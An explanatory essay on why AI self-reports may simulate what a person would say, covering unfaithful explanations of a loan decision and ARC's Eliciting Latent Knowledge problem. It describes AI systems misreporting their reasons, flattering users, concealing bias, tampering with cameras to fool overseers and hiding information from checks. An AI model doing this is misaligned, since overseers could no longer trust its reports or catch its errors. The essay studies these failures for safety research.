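# The human simulator problem in AI self-reports, and how far ground-truth data limits it

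## What a self-report is and how a model learns to give one

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People ask these assistants why they gave a particular answer, how sure they are, and whether they would mind being shut down, and nearly always get a fluent reply. A self-report is a model's statement about its own reasoning, behaviour, knowledge or inner states. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) uses the term mainly for statements about states such as pain and desire. The term also covers a model's explanation of a decision, which is much easier to check than reports of such states.

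A model can give a fluent self-report without introspecting. Models learn language from people, who often describe their own minds and explain their actions, so a model can answer with what a person in its position would say. The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, named this failure the human simulator in 2021.

Reliable self-reports would be very useful because working out what a neural network computes is slow, specialist work, while asking it a question is quick and easy. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that researchers could simply ask a model about its beliefs and goals. Developers already use this method. For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's tests), Anthropic interviewed the model about its circumstances and took its answers at face value when assessing which tasks it prefers. In the same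 document, Anthropic describes the reliability of those answers as highly uncertain.

### A loan decision and the reason given for it

Suppose a bank has a language model screen loan applications. The model reads each file and outputs "approve" or "decline". In one file, the applicant earns 31,000 a year, wants to borrow 12,000, has never missed a payment and lives in a poor part of the city. The model declines the application. When a loan officer asks why, the model answers that the applicant's income is too low for the loan. An auditor then changes only the postcode in the file and runs the model again, and it approves the application.

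What the auditor did is a counterfactual test: change one thing in the input, rerun the model, and see whether the output changes. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, write a version of it as a formula. Let M(x) be the model's output for an input x, let x̃ be the part of the input under suspicion, and let d measure how far two outputs differ. The effect of x̃ is then

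d( M(x), M(x without x̃) ).

In their example, x is a question about the first US president with a hint attached, and x̃ is the hint. The auditor replaces the postcode with another instead of deleting it, because a loan file with no postcode would look odd, and that alone might change the answer.

The test supplies ground truth, an answer that someone has established independently of the report and can score it against. The model said income, but the auditor found, without asking the model, that the postcode made the difference in this file. The model may have weighed income against the local cost of living, which would make its answer partly right. The auditor can test this by restoring the original postcode and raising the income to 40,000 and then 50,000. If the model still declines, that explanation looks weak.

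Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a single changed decision could be luck, and the auditor should run each version of the file many times. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper on self-explanations, warns that asking for an explanation may itself influence the decision, so the auditor must word the request the same way for both versions. The paper also doubts that existing tests of such explanations suit them at all. The test can show that the postcode mattered, but not how. The network may have treated it as a sign of wealth, ethnicity, or something nobody has thought of.

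An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the behaviour, and plausible if it sounds right to people, whether or not it is faithful. "Income too low" is plausible because lenders do turn people down for low income, but it is unfaithful here because the postcode decided the outcome. The same sentence would be faithful in another applicant's file where income did decide, so the wording alone can't show whether an explanation is faithful. "I declined because of the postcode" would have been faithful in the first file but implausible to a bank. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, applies the same two terms to reports of states, such as "I'm frustrated".

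When the model falsely gives "income" as its reason for rejecting a loan, the loan officer closes the file. The applicant takes on extra shifts, applies again and is rejected again. Had the model given no reason, the officer might have called the auditor sooner. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) write in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* that convincing but wrong explanations lead to unsupported confidence. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that demand for user-friendly products pushes developers to make explanations more plausible, possibly at the expense of faithfulness. Researchers have caught real models giving false reasons in tests much like the auditor's.

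### What the network computes and what it learns from people

Explaining why a model would say "income" starts with how it produces any word. The program cuts text into tokens, which are roughly word-sized pieces. For each token, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer after layer, and from the last layer it derives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In Llama-3.1-8B, the fairly small model that Li and colleagues set out to explain, each list holds about four thousand numbers. If the postcode tipped the loan decision, it did so in the activations, and no sentence anywhere records that it did.

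When the loan officer asks for a reason, the model repeats the same process on a longer text, which now contains the file, the decision and the question. *From Plausible to Actionable* concludes that a self-explanation comes out of the same process as the original prediction, without access to information about that process. The explanation does come from the same process, but the claim about access seems too strong. A model computing a later word draws on activations from earlier words, so traces of the real cause could in principle reach the explanation. Binder and colleagues reserve the word "introspection" for something like this case, where knowledge comes from a model's internal states and not from its training data. Whether the traces reach the explanation depends on what the model learned to do with them, and the architecture does not guarantee it.

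A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, when developers train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of human writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting this writing well requires modeling people. In their example, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. The training text also shows how people explain themselves. Perez and Long note that it contains human reports of desires and conversations about consciousness. It presumably also contains many refusal letters that cite income and very few that cite a postcode.

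Even after training, assistants sometimes describe themselves as if they were human. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a small vending business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. This description did not come from introspection. Marks and colleagues explain such cases by the human characters the network learned to imitate, and it is hard to think of a better explanation.

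*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) reports the same thing under more controlled conditions. Šekrst asked the finished assistant version of OLMo 2, an open model with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), to write a diary entry as itself. In 24 of 25 attempts, it described a human day, with walks by the river and birdsong in the morning.

### Example dialogues and human ratings

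After pretraining, a network continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. This usually begins with more next-token prediction, on a much smaller set of dialogues in which an assistant answers well. People choose these dialogues, and their choices shape how the assistant describes itself.

Šekrst counted phrases in the training texts of open models. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a collection of 383 billion tokens that predates chat assistants. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a newer collection, and 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues. She then tested how OLMo 2 completed the sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have...". After four trillion tokens of pretraining, the model gave "access" a probability of 0.96 and "feelings" 0.0013. These probabilities follow how often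 people write those words after "I don't have" and have nothing to do with machines. After training on about 0.65 billion tokens of example dialogues, the probability of "feelings" was 0.25.

Developers next train the model on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers and pick the better one. A second network learns to predict their picks, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that this network scores highly. A related method, direct preference optimization, skips the second network and trains on the pairs of answers directly. In both methods, raters compare the text of the answers and never see the model's activations. If a rater sees the loan file with two explanations, one citing income and one citing the postcode, the income explanation will probably win because it sounds like a competent loan officer. The postcode explanation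 could win only if somebody had run the auditor's test and told the rater the result.

Šekrst measured the effect of this stage separately on questions about inner life. OLMo 2 claimed an inner life in 25.2% of its answers to plainly worded questions before the stage and in 12.4% after it. She argues that if the model did have inner states and some of its denials were false, the rating process would not have detected this, so the model would deny them just as often. Likewise, a model whose training rewards claims of feeling would make those claims just as often if they were false. Training also did not give OLMo 2 one settled answer. The finished assistant denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to the plain question, but said it was conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly.

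Her models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. She also grants that a complete history of a sentence does not prove that no inner state helped produce it, since people learn their words for feelings from others too. Still, there is some evidence of the same influence in a far larger system, Claude Mythos Preview, which often hedges about its own experience with lines such as "I genuinely don't know what I am". Anthropic traced examples of this hedging with influence functions, which estimate which training data contributed most to an output, and often found material about whether models are conscious. One probable source is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and calls Claude's moral status uncertain. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as crucial to training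 and as directly shaping Claude's behaviour. Anthropic found the hedging excessive but did not regard it as pure recitation, because it drew on varied data and took varied forms.

Marks and colleagues list four ways a developer can handle an assistant's talk about emotions. The developer can train it to say that it has none, train it to express whatever users like best, give it a stock reply about uncertainty, or interfere as little as possible, in which case the assistant will probably copy the emotional language in its pretraining text. The same pretrained network could therefore give four different self-reports depending on the developer's choice, and none of the options requires anyone to find out what happens inside it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that one model can role-play a character that claims to be conscious just as well as one that denies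 it.

### Training on known answers and testing on held-out questions

Developers could instead reward true self-reports. Perez and Long proposed training models on many questions about themselves to which the trainers already know the answers. The bank's auditor could run the counterfactual test on ten thousand files, record whether the postcode, income or debts changed the outcome in each, and train the model to report the recorded result. Answering "income" would then earn a reward only in the files where income changed the outcome.

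High scores on those ten thousand files would prove little, because the model might have memorised them. Evaluators therefore test the model on questions held out of training. Li and colleagues trained models to describe what activates a network's features, which are patterns in its activations that each respond to a particular kind of input, such as city names. They held out 1,550 features for the test. They also built a simple baseline that finds the most similar feature from training and repeats its description. A model that scores no higher than this baseline may have learned nothing beyond matching new cases to old ones.

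The distance between the held-out questions and the training questions matters a great deal. New files from the same bank are an easier test than questions about why the model rejected a job applicant. Ground truth also becomes scarcer as the questions move further from the training set. Madsen and colleagues call it inaccessible for explanations in general, partly because many companies let outsiders send text to a model and read the output but not inspect its internals. The counterfactual test avoids that problem because it only requires rerunning the model. But nobody knows what to change in the input to find out whether a model minds being shut down, and for questions like that, a good score on questions about postcodes is indirect evidence at best.

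## The human simulator and the direct translator

Trainers who reward true answers to checkable questions hope the model will also answer truthfully when nobody can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines how that hope could fail. The problem is usually called ELK. The report's questions are about a diamond in a room rather than the model itself, which keeps the argument simple because everyone agrees on what it means for a diamond to be missing.

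### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It is full of sensors and machinery that can stop a thief. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't work out how to operate the machinery against a clever thief, so an AI operates it.

This AI is built around a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of the footage that would follow. People watch predicted videos and judge how good they look, and another model learns to predict their judgements. The system searches many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video gets the best score.

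The search scores action sequences by their camera footage, so one that feeds the camera a false picture, or swaps the diamond for a good fake, would score just as well as one that stops the robber. The owner can't catch this by reading the action sequence because it is too complicated to follow. Christiano and colleagues recommend adding more cameras, which would help, but they dislike the idea of an owner having to keep adding sensors to guard against his own security system. A capable enough system might also get around the added cameras.

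However, the predictor's internal state should contain the missing information. If the plan involves rigging the camera, the predictor can forecast the footage correctly only if its computation takes the rigging into account. This is the sense in which Christiano and colleagues say the predictor "knows" about the tampering. An owner who could get a true answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" could reject every plan that produces a "no" without finding out how the tampering works.

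To get such answers, the trainers attach a reporter that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in words. They can't train it on invisible tampering because they would label those cases wrongly. So they let a weak AI run the vault, one whose plans people can follow and whose tampering, if any, is obvious. They train the reporter on these easy cases and hope that it still tells the truth when a stronger AI takes over.

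### Two Bayes nets and two reporters

What the reporter might learn depends on how the predictor works internally. Christiano and colleagues assume, as a test case, that it uses a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of facts that may or may not hold, called nodes, with arrows showing which facts depend directly on which others. For example, "the camera shows a diamond" might have arrows coming in from "the diamond is in the room" and "someone has hacked the camera". For each node, the net gives the probability of each possible value, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Together these probabilities determine how likely each combination of values is across the whole net. Inference means using the known values of some nodes to work out how likely the values of the others are, and in a large net it can take an enormous amount of computation.

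The predictor's net has nodes for the footage before the actions, the actions, the footage afterwards, and many things in between, some as fine-grained as the voltage on one wire. The predictor fills in the earlier footage and the actions, infers the rest, and reads off the later footage. The people who label the training data have their own net, with nodes for things like diamonds and robbers. They see both pieces of footage and the actions, infer what happened, and answer based on that inference.

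A direct translator works out the value of each human node from the predictor's nodes. Suppose the predictor has one node for every point in space, recording what is there, while people think of the diamond as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The translator looks through the points until it finds the diamond, then converts its coordinates into one of those phrases. Its answer depends on where the predictor places the diamond, regardless of what the camera shows.

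A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and runs human inference on them. It ignores everything else in the predictor, including the node that records the tampering. Christiano and colleagues write that the translator fills in what a person should believe, while the simulator fills in what a person would believe after seeing that footage and those actions. If asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the two would answer as follows.

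| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber openly takes the diamond | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber swaps in a fake that no viewer could spot | An apparent diamond | No | Yes |

The third row is the one the owner cares about, and the training data contain no cases like it.

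### Why both reporters get the same loss

The loss is a number that measures how far a network's answers are from the labels, and training adjusts the network to make it smaller. Let v stand for the footage and actions in one case, z for the predictor's internal state, H(v) for the labeller's answer and T(z) for the direct translator's. The human simulator's answer is H(v) by definition. If ℓ is the penalty for an answer that differs from the label, the losses are

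human simulator: average of ℓ( H(v), H(v) ) = 0

direct translator: average of ℓ( T(z), H(v) ).

The labellers are right on the easy cases. If the predictor is right too, T(z) equals H(v) and the translator's loss is also zero. Both reporters therefore fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind would not change this. The outcome depends on which reporter the training procedure reaches first or more easily.

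The two reporters score equally well when the labels are correct, but labelling mistakes can favour the human simulator. Suppose the labellers judge 10,000 videos and miss a quick swap in ten of them. The direct translator answers "no" for those ten, but they are labelled "yes", so training penalises the true answer. The human simulator answers "yes" for all ten and keeps its perfect score. It gains this advantage only from mistakes that a model of the labeller could predict, since a misclick would lower both reporters' scores equally.

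Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the effect of labelling mistakes. Trainers could penalise an answer only when a person judges it clearly worse than an alternative, have an AI critic point out what a labeller may have missed, or recheck the few examples that most affect the reporter. They consider these mistakes easier to manage than the other problem, which is that both reporters would fit even perfect labels equally well. Experiments described later test whether real networks copy their labellers' mistakes.

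### Attempts to get better data

The rest of the report is a game on paper between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which that training produces a bad reporter, and the builder can object that the world makes no sense or make a new proposal. To win, the breaker must show that the reporter gives a plainly wrong answer about something concrete even though the predictor's computation tracks the truth. A robber swapping the diamond for a fake would count, but someone replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years would not, because people could argue about whether it is still the same diamond.

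The builder's obvious move is to find cases that would fool an observer but where the trainers know the truth. Of the two reporters, only a direct translator would get these cases right. To create them, the builder could have a trusted operator run the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and says that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the same wrong answer and loses points.

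The breaker replies with a simulator of a more thorough observer, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter gets every training case right except those where the predictor itself was fooled, which the direct translator also gets wrong. But a superhuman AI might attack the camera through some fact about transistors that no person knows. An observer limited to human knowledge would miss the attack however carefully they checked, so the reporter would report that all is well.

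The builder could then try to expand human knowledge with AI assistants that do research, explain it to the operator and help set harder traps. Christiano and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that such assistants would be honest, so the breaker argues instead that they might need too much computation. Training a future version of AlphaFold, the network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation than training a system that can explain to people why each protein folds as it does. If explanations take that much more computation, the assisted operator will always understand less than the predictor, and a simulator of that operator will miss whatever the operator still misses. The counterexample relies on a rule that the solution may use only a little more computation than training the AI without it. The rule is reasonable because developers under competition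 might skip a precaution that needs much more, but a developer willing to use the extra computation could escape this particular counterexample.

A more speculative proposal skips the research and searches directly for the changes to the human Bayes net that would let people best predict the footage. But the net that predicts best may have no node for diamonds. People would then have an excellent model of the vault but be unable to tell from it where the diamond is, so the original problem would remain. ARC uses the term "ontology identification" for the task of mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report, describes this mapping as the core difficulty.

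In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a competition for new ideas and received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes some that would train the reporter on a series of increasingly careful judges, in the hope that it extrapolates to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to imitate a judge somewhat better than the last one in the series, and a clever enough plan could still fool that judge. Other proposals would train the reporter in simulated worlds, where the programmers know every fact. ARC doubted that anyone could build simulations close enough to reality, and a reporter that translates in a simulation might not do so outside it.

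These replies all assume that the labels ultimately come from someone's understanding of what happened. The breaker's job gets harder if trainers can establish the truth some other way. Christiano and colleagues agree that such labels would favour the direct translator. Their only doubt is whether anyone could get these labels for every kind of tampering a superhuman system might attempt.

### Attempts to penalise the human simulator

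If a human simulator and a direct translator fit the data equally well, trainers can add a penalty to the loss for some feature of the reporter other than its answers. Penalising complexity looks promising because a human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator only needs a mapping from the predictor's concepts to human ones. The penalty should therefore favour the translator.

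The direct translator's dictionary grows with the predictor, while the human simulator's model of human reasoning doesn't. Christiano and colleagues show this in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to three rules. Their predictor tracks single cells, while the people in this world see only rough counts and think in terms of larger objects that move, flicker or stay put. To report on an object, the translator must store its exact pattern of cells, so its description grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The human simulator needs only a description of how the objects behave, which grows more slowly. If the objects are big enough, the simulator is the simpler program.

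Penalising computation time is more promising. The predictor has already done its inference, so the translator can look up the answer, while the simulator must do human inference from scratch. The breaker objects that in a net with ten trillion nodes, looking up the answer could mean reading a vast number of them, so simulating a person might be quicker. The builder can respond by filling the training set with cases where human inference is slow. Some of these would not help, since an encrypted message could defeat both reporters and so favour neither. But Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever dataset would give the translator a lasting speed advantage.

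They also tried to use the order in which the predictor works things out. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, but the simulator has to wait for the rip, because that affects what a viewer will believe. Trainers could therefore penalise reporters that depend on the later stages of the prediction. But suppose the robber first rigs the camera perfectly, then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will think the diamond is safe but still uncertain whether it is, so a reporter under pressure to answer early would say "safe".

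A subtler penalty applies to odd patterns across many answers. Suppose a plan repeatedly reads the same memory location, which looks harmless but can disable the camera. For such a plan, the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance and a genuine rescue of the diamond a 1% chance, so the footage shows a safe diamond about half the time. A person who doesn't know what the memory trick does considers tampering and rescue equally likely explanations. The human simulator will therefore report tampering in about a quarter of all cases and a safe diamond in about another quarter, but almost never both, whereas two unrelated events with those frequencies would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator's answers don't have this pattern, because the two events are unrelated in the predictor's model. Trainers could penalise the pattern without knowing what the memory trick does.

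The breaker responds with a reporter that starts from the simulator's answers and adjusts them until the suspicious pattern disappears. This reporter would have to find where human expectations go wrong, which might require running the huge predictor many times. But a rough model somewhere between the human's and the predictor's could supply the same corrections with far less computation. Christiano and colleagues call their case against consistency checks "very far from watertight", and it is probably the weakest of their counterexamples.

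### Rewarding answers that vary

The same footage can come from a world where the diamond is safe or from one where a hacked camera hides the theft. The human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds because its answers depend only on the footage, while the direct translator's answers differ. Some of the 2022 entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes.

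ARC replied that a reporter can vary its answers without tracking the truth. Computer programs often generate random choices from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same choices. A human simulator could work out which scenarios a person would consider possible after seeing the footage, then use the predictor's internal state as a seed to pick one. If a person would give theft a 10% chance, the reporter would report a theft in about one case in ten. Its answers would be plausible and would depend on the predictor's state, but they would have nothing to do with what happened to the diamond.

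A stronger version rewards answers that are useful to a second AI, for example one that tries to guess the predictor's activations. Arbitrary answers are harder for the second AI to use, but the reporter could hide information in its choice of words. If trainers restricted the wording and demanded consistent answers, the reporter might instead hide the information in its answers to questions that the footage leaves open, such as whether someone tampered with the camera. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) awarded prizes to proposals that got this far, because defeating them took an extra pessimistic assumption. The simple reward for variable answers earned only an honourable mention. ARC paid out $274,000 in total, but none of the prize-winning proposals survived every counterexample.

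### What a worst-case argument can show

To produce a counterexample, the breaker only has to describe a possible world, and Christiano and colleagues say that a training method must not fail in it "regardless of how likely that is". They know that real networks are messier than Bayes nets, but they argue that a method that works for messy networks should also work in this simpler case, so a failure there is a bad sign. They chose such a strict standard because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning. The report gives Christiano's estimate of about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

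The equal-loss argument is stronger than the counterexamples to the penalties because it doesn't depend on Bayes nets. For any network, if two reporters agree on every training case, a perfect training score cannot show which one the trainers have. Each counterexample also relies on guesses about the relative size or speed of programs that nobody has built.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would favour the direct translator, but say nobody has shown that it reliably does. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, and reading off the answer looks easier than simulating a person who watches the footage. But they argue that the insides of large language models already look strange enough to make translation long and complicated. In an appendix, they add that a predictor trained on the real world probably already contains a good model of people, which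 the reporter could reuse to simulate a person with little extra work. This last point seems hard to dismiss for chat assistants, since they begin as networks trained to continue human writing.

According to ARC, many machine learning researchers hold the related view that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest because each later step is small. Trainers could start with a simple predictor that is easy to translate, and update the reporter a little every time the predictor improves. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that gradually develops a second way of representing the world. For example, a predictor that represented the Game of Life only as cells might begin to represent whole objects too. The translator would suddenly need a second method of translation, and simulating people may be easier than learning one. The resulting reporter could tell the truth about some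 things and simulate people about others, depending on how the predictor stores them. This mixture would be hard to detect because the reporter could still have a high average score.

If Christiano and colleagues had to use a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters on different data with different penalties, and distrust any plan that even one reporter flagged. A human simulator errs by saying what people would believe, so when reporters disagree, an alarming answer that no person would have given deserves the most attention. This helps only if at least one reporter is a direct translator.

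### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

When it published the report in 2021, ARC hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. It has since turned to the more basic task of finding mechanistic explanations, which would let researchers predict a network's behaviour by analysing its internal computation instead of running it many times and counting the results. Christiano (2026), again ARC's executive director, set out the plan in *Returning to ARC*. ARC would explain why a network behaves well in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and train against those predictions. If a model told the truth only when it appeared to be in training, a good explanation should reveal that before deployment.

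Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left doubting that its agenda was viable. One of his objections in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) concerns facts that have no deeper explanation. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" just because the two words go together in its data. If ARC's explanations can include such brute facts, they might also include "the model behaves nicely when asked to", and could then miss deception. In a 2026 reply, a researcher who had returned to ARC, evidently Christiano, wrote that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system and to accept brute facts only about outside data, preferring the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. He added that separating the two kinds of fact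 still takes real work and is not currently ARC's main focus.

The discussion under *Returning to ARC* also returns to the original problem. With a good explanation of a model, ARC could estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. That would expose a great deal, but not an AI that takes control without the investigators noticing. To catch such an AI, ARC would have to define the training goal by what causes the observations, not by the observations themselves, just as the vault's owner needs to ask about the diamond and not the footage. Christiano reports that ARC has spent little time on this lately because finding explanations at all is the bottleneck. ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers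 redundant, and thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance ARC will know within six to twelve months.

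## What it means for a self-report to simulate a human

In the SmartVault, the diamond, the predictor and the reporter are separate. When a loan model explains its own decision, the same network makes the decision and reports on it, and what caused the decision is also inside that network.

The definition of the human simulator also applies to self-reports, with text in place of the camera footage. Here the text consists of the file, the decision and the loan officer's question. A human simulator works out from this text what a person would say, while a direct translator describes what happened in the activations between the file and the decision.

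Two versions of the loan model could decline the same applicant on identical text, one because of income and the other because of the postcode. The problem with a human simulator is that it would give the same reason in both versions even though the causes differ, whereas a direct translator would give different reasons. The comparison needs two versions because the text largely fixes the activations within a single network, so any answer is in some sense computed from the text.

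Direct translation is also harder here than in the vault, where the predictor has already computed the diamond's location. The loan model has to process the postcode to be influenced by it, but it doesn't have to record that the postcode mattered. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes this point with a sentiment classifier, which uses its internal states to classify a text, though nobody takes that as introspection on those states. A truthful reporter may therefore have to reconstruct the cause of a decision. Checking the report is easier, however, because the auditor can rerun the loan model with another postcode, whereas the vault's owner has no way to detect a perfect fake.

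### Three answers a model could copy

In the vault example, "what a human would say" fairly clearly meant what the labellers believed about the diamond. For self-reports, it could refer to any of three different answers.

A model could copy what people say about their own minds. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote the poem. Gemini described brainstorming, picturing a family of elephants on the savanna, and revising after it had "read the poem aloud several times", though it had no way of reading anything aloud. A loan model making the same mistake might say that it had a bad feeling about the file.

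The model could also copy what people would guess about a machine. The loan model might report that it applies one scoring formula to every applicant, because people expect that of a computer. Or it could give whatever answer an evaluator would rate highly, even if the evaluator doesn't believe it is the whole truth. For example, it might report that it declined the loan on affordability grounds, in line with responsible lending policy.

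Copying people and pleasing evaluators can lead a model to opposite self-reports. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) had 41 models answer questionnaire items both as themselves and as a typical person. On distress items, the quarter of models least likely to claim distress, loss of control and similar states averaged 0.19 as themselves and 0.47 as a person, on an agreement scale from 0 to 1. The quarter most likely to claim such states changed little, from 0.54 to 0.58. The 0.19 is bound to be low because the models were sorted by their own answers, but the 0.47 shows that the same models could readily produce the human answer and gave a different one about themselves.

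Plisiecki and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to post-training. In their comparison of 67 open models before and after post-training, claims of warmth, absorption and meaning rose in 62. Claims of distress barely changed on average, but rose or fell sharply depending on the developer. So an evaluator who finds a model talking like a person has found only one kind of human simulation, and a developer could remove it by training the model to give approved answers. None of these scores shows what states the models have, if any.

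### Other ways to arrive at "income"

Several different processes could lead the loan model to say "income" about a file where the postcode decided, and they call for different remedies.

A sycophantic model tells people what they seem to want to hear. If one loan officer asks "It was the income, wasn't it?" and another asks "It was the debts, wasn't it?", the model agrees with both. A human simulator that has learned what lenders usually say would answer "income" to both. But a simulator that predicts what the person asking would approve of is no different from a sycophantic model. Sycophancy can also affect the decision instead of the report. Belinda Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, imagines a medical model that changes its diagnosis to match a user's suggestion. In that case, the truthful self-report would be that the suggestion influenced the diagnosis.

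Psychologists call a false account confabulation when the person giving it doesn't mean to deceive. If the loan model cites a court judgment that appears nowhere in the file, it is confabulating but not simulating a person, because nobody reading the file would say that. Unlike a confabulation, a simulated answer can be true. The two often overlap, and their wording may not help to catch either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a 2006 study in which people explained their choices, some of which the experimenters had secretly manipulated. The wording of the explanations differed little between manipulated and real choices.

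A model may lack the information it needs to explain its decision. If no trace of the postcode reaches the computation that produces the explanation, "I can't tell which item decided it" is an honest answer. If the model answers "income" anyway, it lacks the information and is also simulating a human. The ELK argument concerns the worse case, where the information is available and the reporter doesn't use it. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which case an evaluator has found.

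The model could also base its self-report on its own visible output. Suppose it has declined fifty files in one conversation, notices that most came from the same district, and says that it seems to go by postcode. This is true and useful, but the auditor could have inferred it from the same decisions. Comșa and Shanahan found a real case when they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, was high or low. At a low setting, Gemini noted that its recent responses had been consistent and correctly guessed "relatively low". They count this as a minimal form of introspection because the setting affected the text and the text affected the report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) objects to definitions this loose, since another model could read the same transcript and reach the same conclusion. The objection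 seems right about what to call introspection, but a loan officer who wants an accurate report doesn't need it to come from introspection.

A loan model that gives a false answer is lying only if it has the true cause available and answers "income" because that serves some aim, such as keeping the auditor from changing the model. A human simulator would give the same answer whether or not it served an aim.

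Evaluators face the same uncertainty with real models. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested loan decisions and found that five models favoured female applicants without mentioning this bias in their reasoning. Both Gemma models also responded to the applicant's language proficiency and to a formal tone. The models may have left out gender because they were unaware of its influence, because they were simulating a human's explanation, or because they were concealing the bias. Only further experiments could distinguish these possibilities.

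### People explaining their own behaviour

People fail in a similar way, and the experiments that showed this suggest how to test a model. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 81 students memorised word pairs and later named things such as a detergent. Pairs like "ocean-moon" raised the frequency of answers like "Tide" from 10% to 20% on average. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. In another study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and virtually all of them denied that position had affected their choice.

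Nisbett and Wilson then described the word experiment to outsiders, who guessed which pairs would influence which answers. Their guesses tended to agree with the students' explanations, but both had a slightly negative correlation with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for the cause of their behaviour judge what would plausibly cause it, rather than finding the cause by introspection. An outsider can make that judgement just as well.

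An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows is the closest parallel to the loan file. Women read an application for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the application estimated the same influences. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

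| What the readers rated | Readers' reports and observers' estimates | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | .89 | −.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be to clients | .84 | .14 |
| How intelligent she was | .99 | .94 |
| How flexible she would be | .77 | .11 |

The readers were very accurate on intelligence, but the observers scored .98, so the readers' accuracy is no evidence that they had introspected. People in that culture agree on what should count as a sign of intelligence, and here the shared belief happened to be right.

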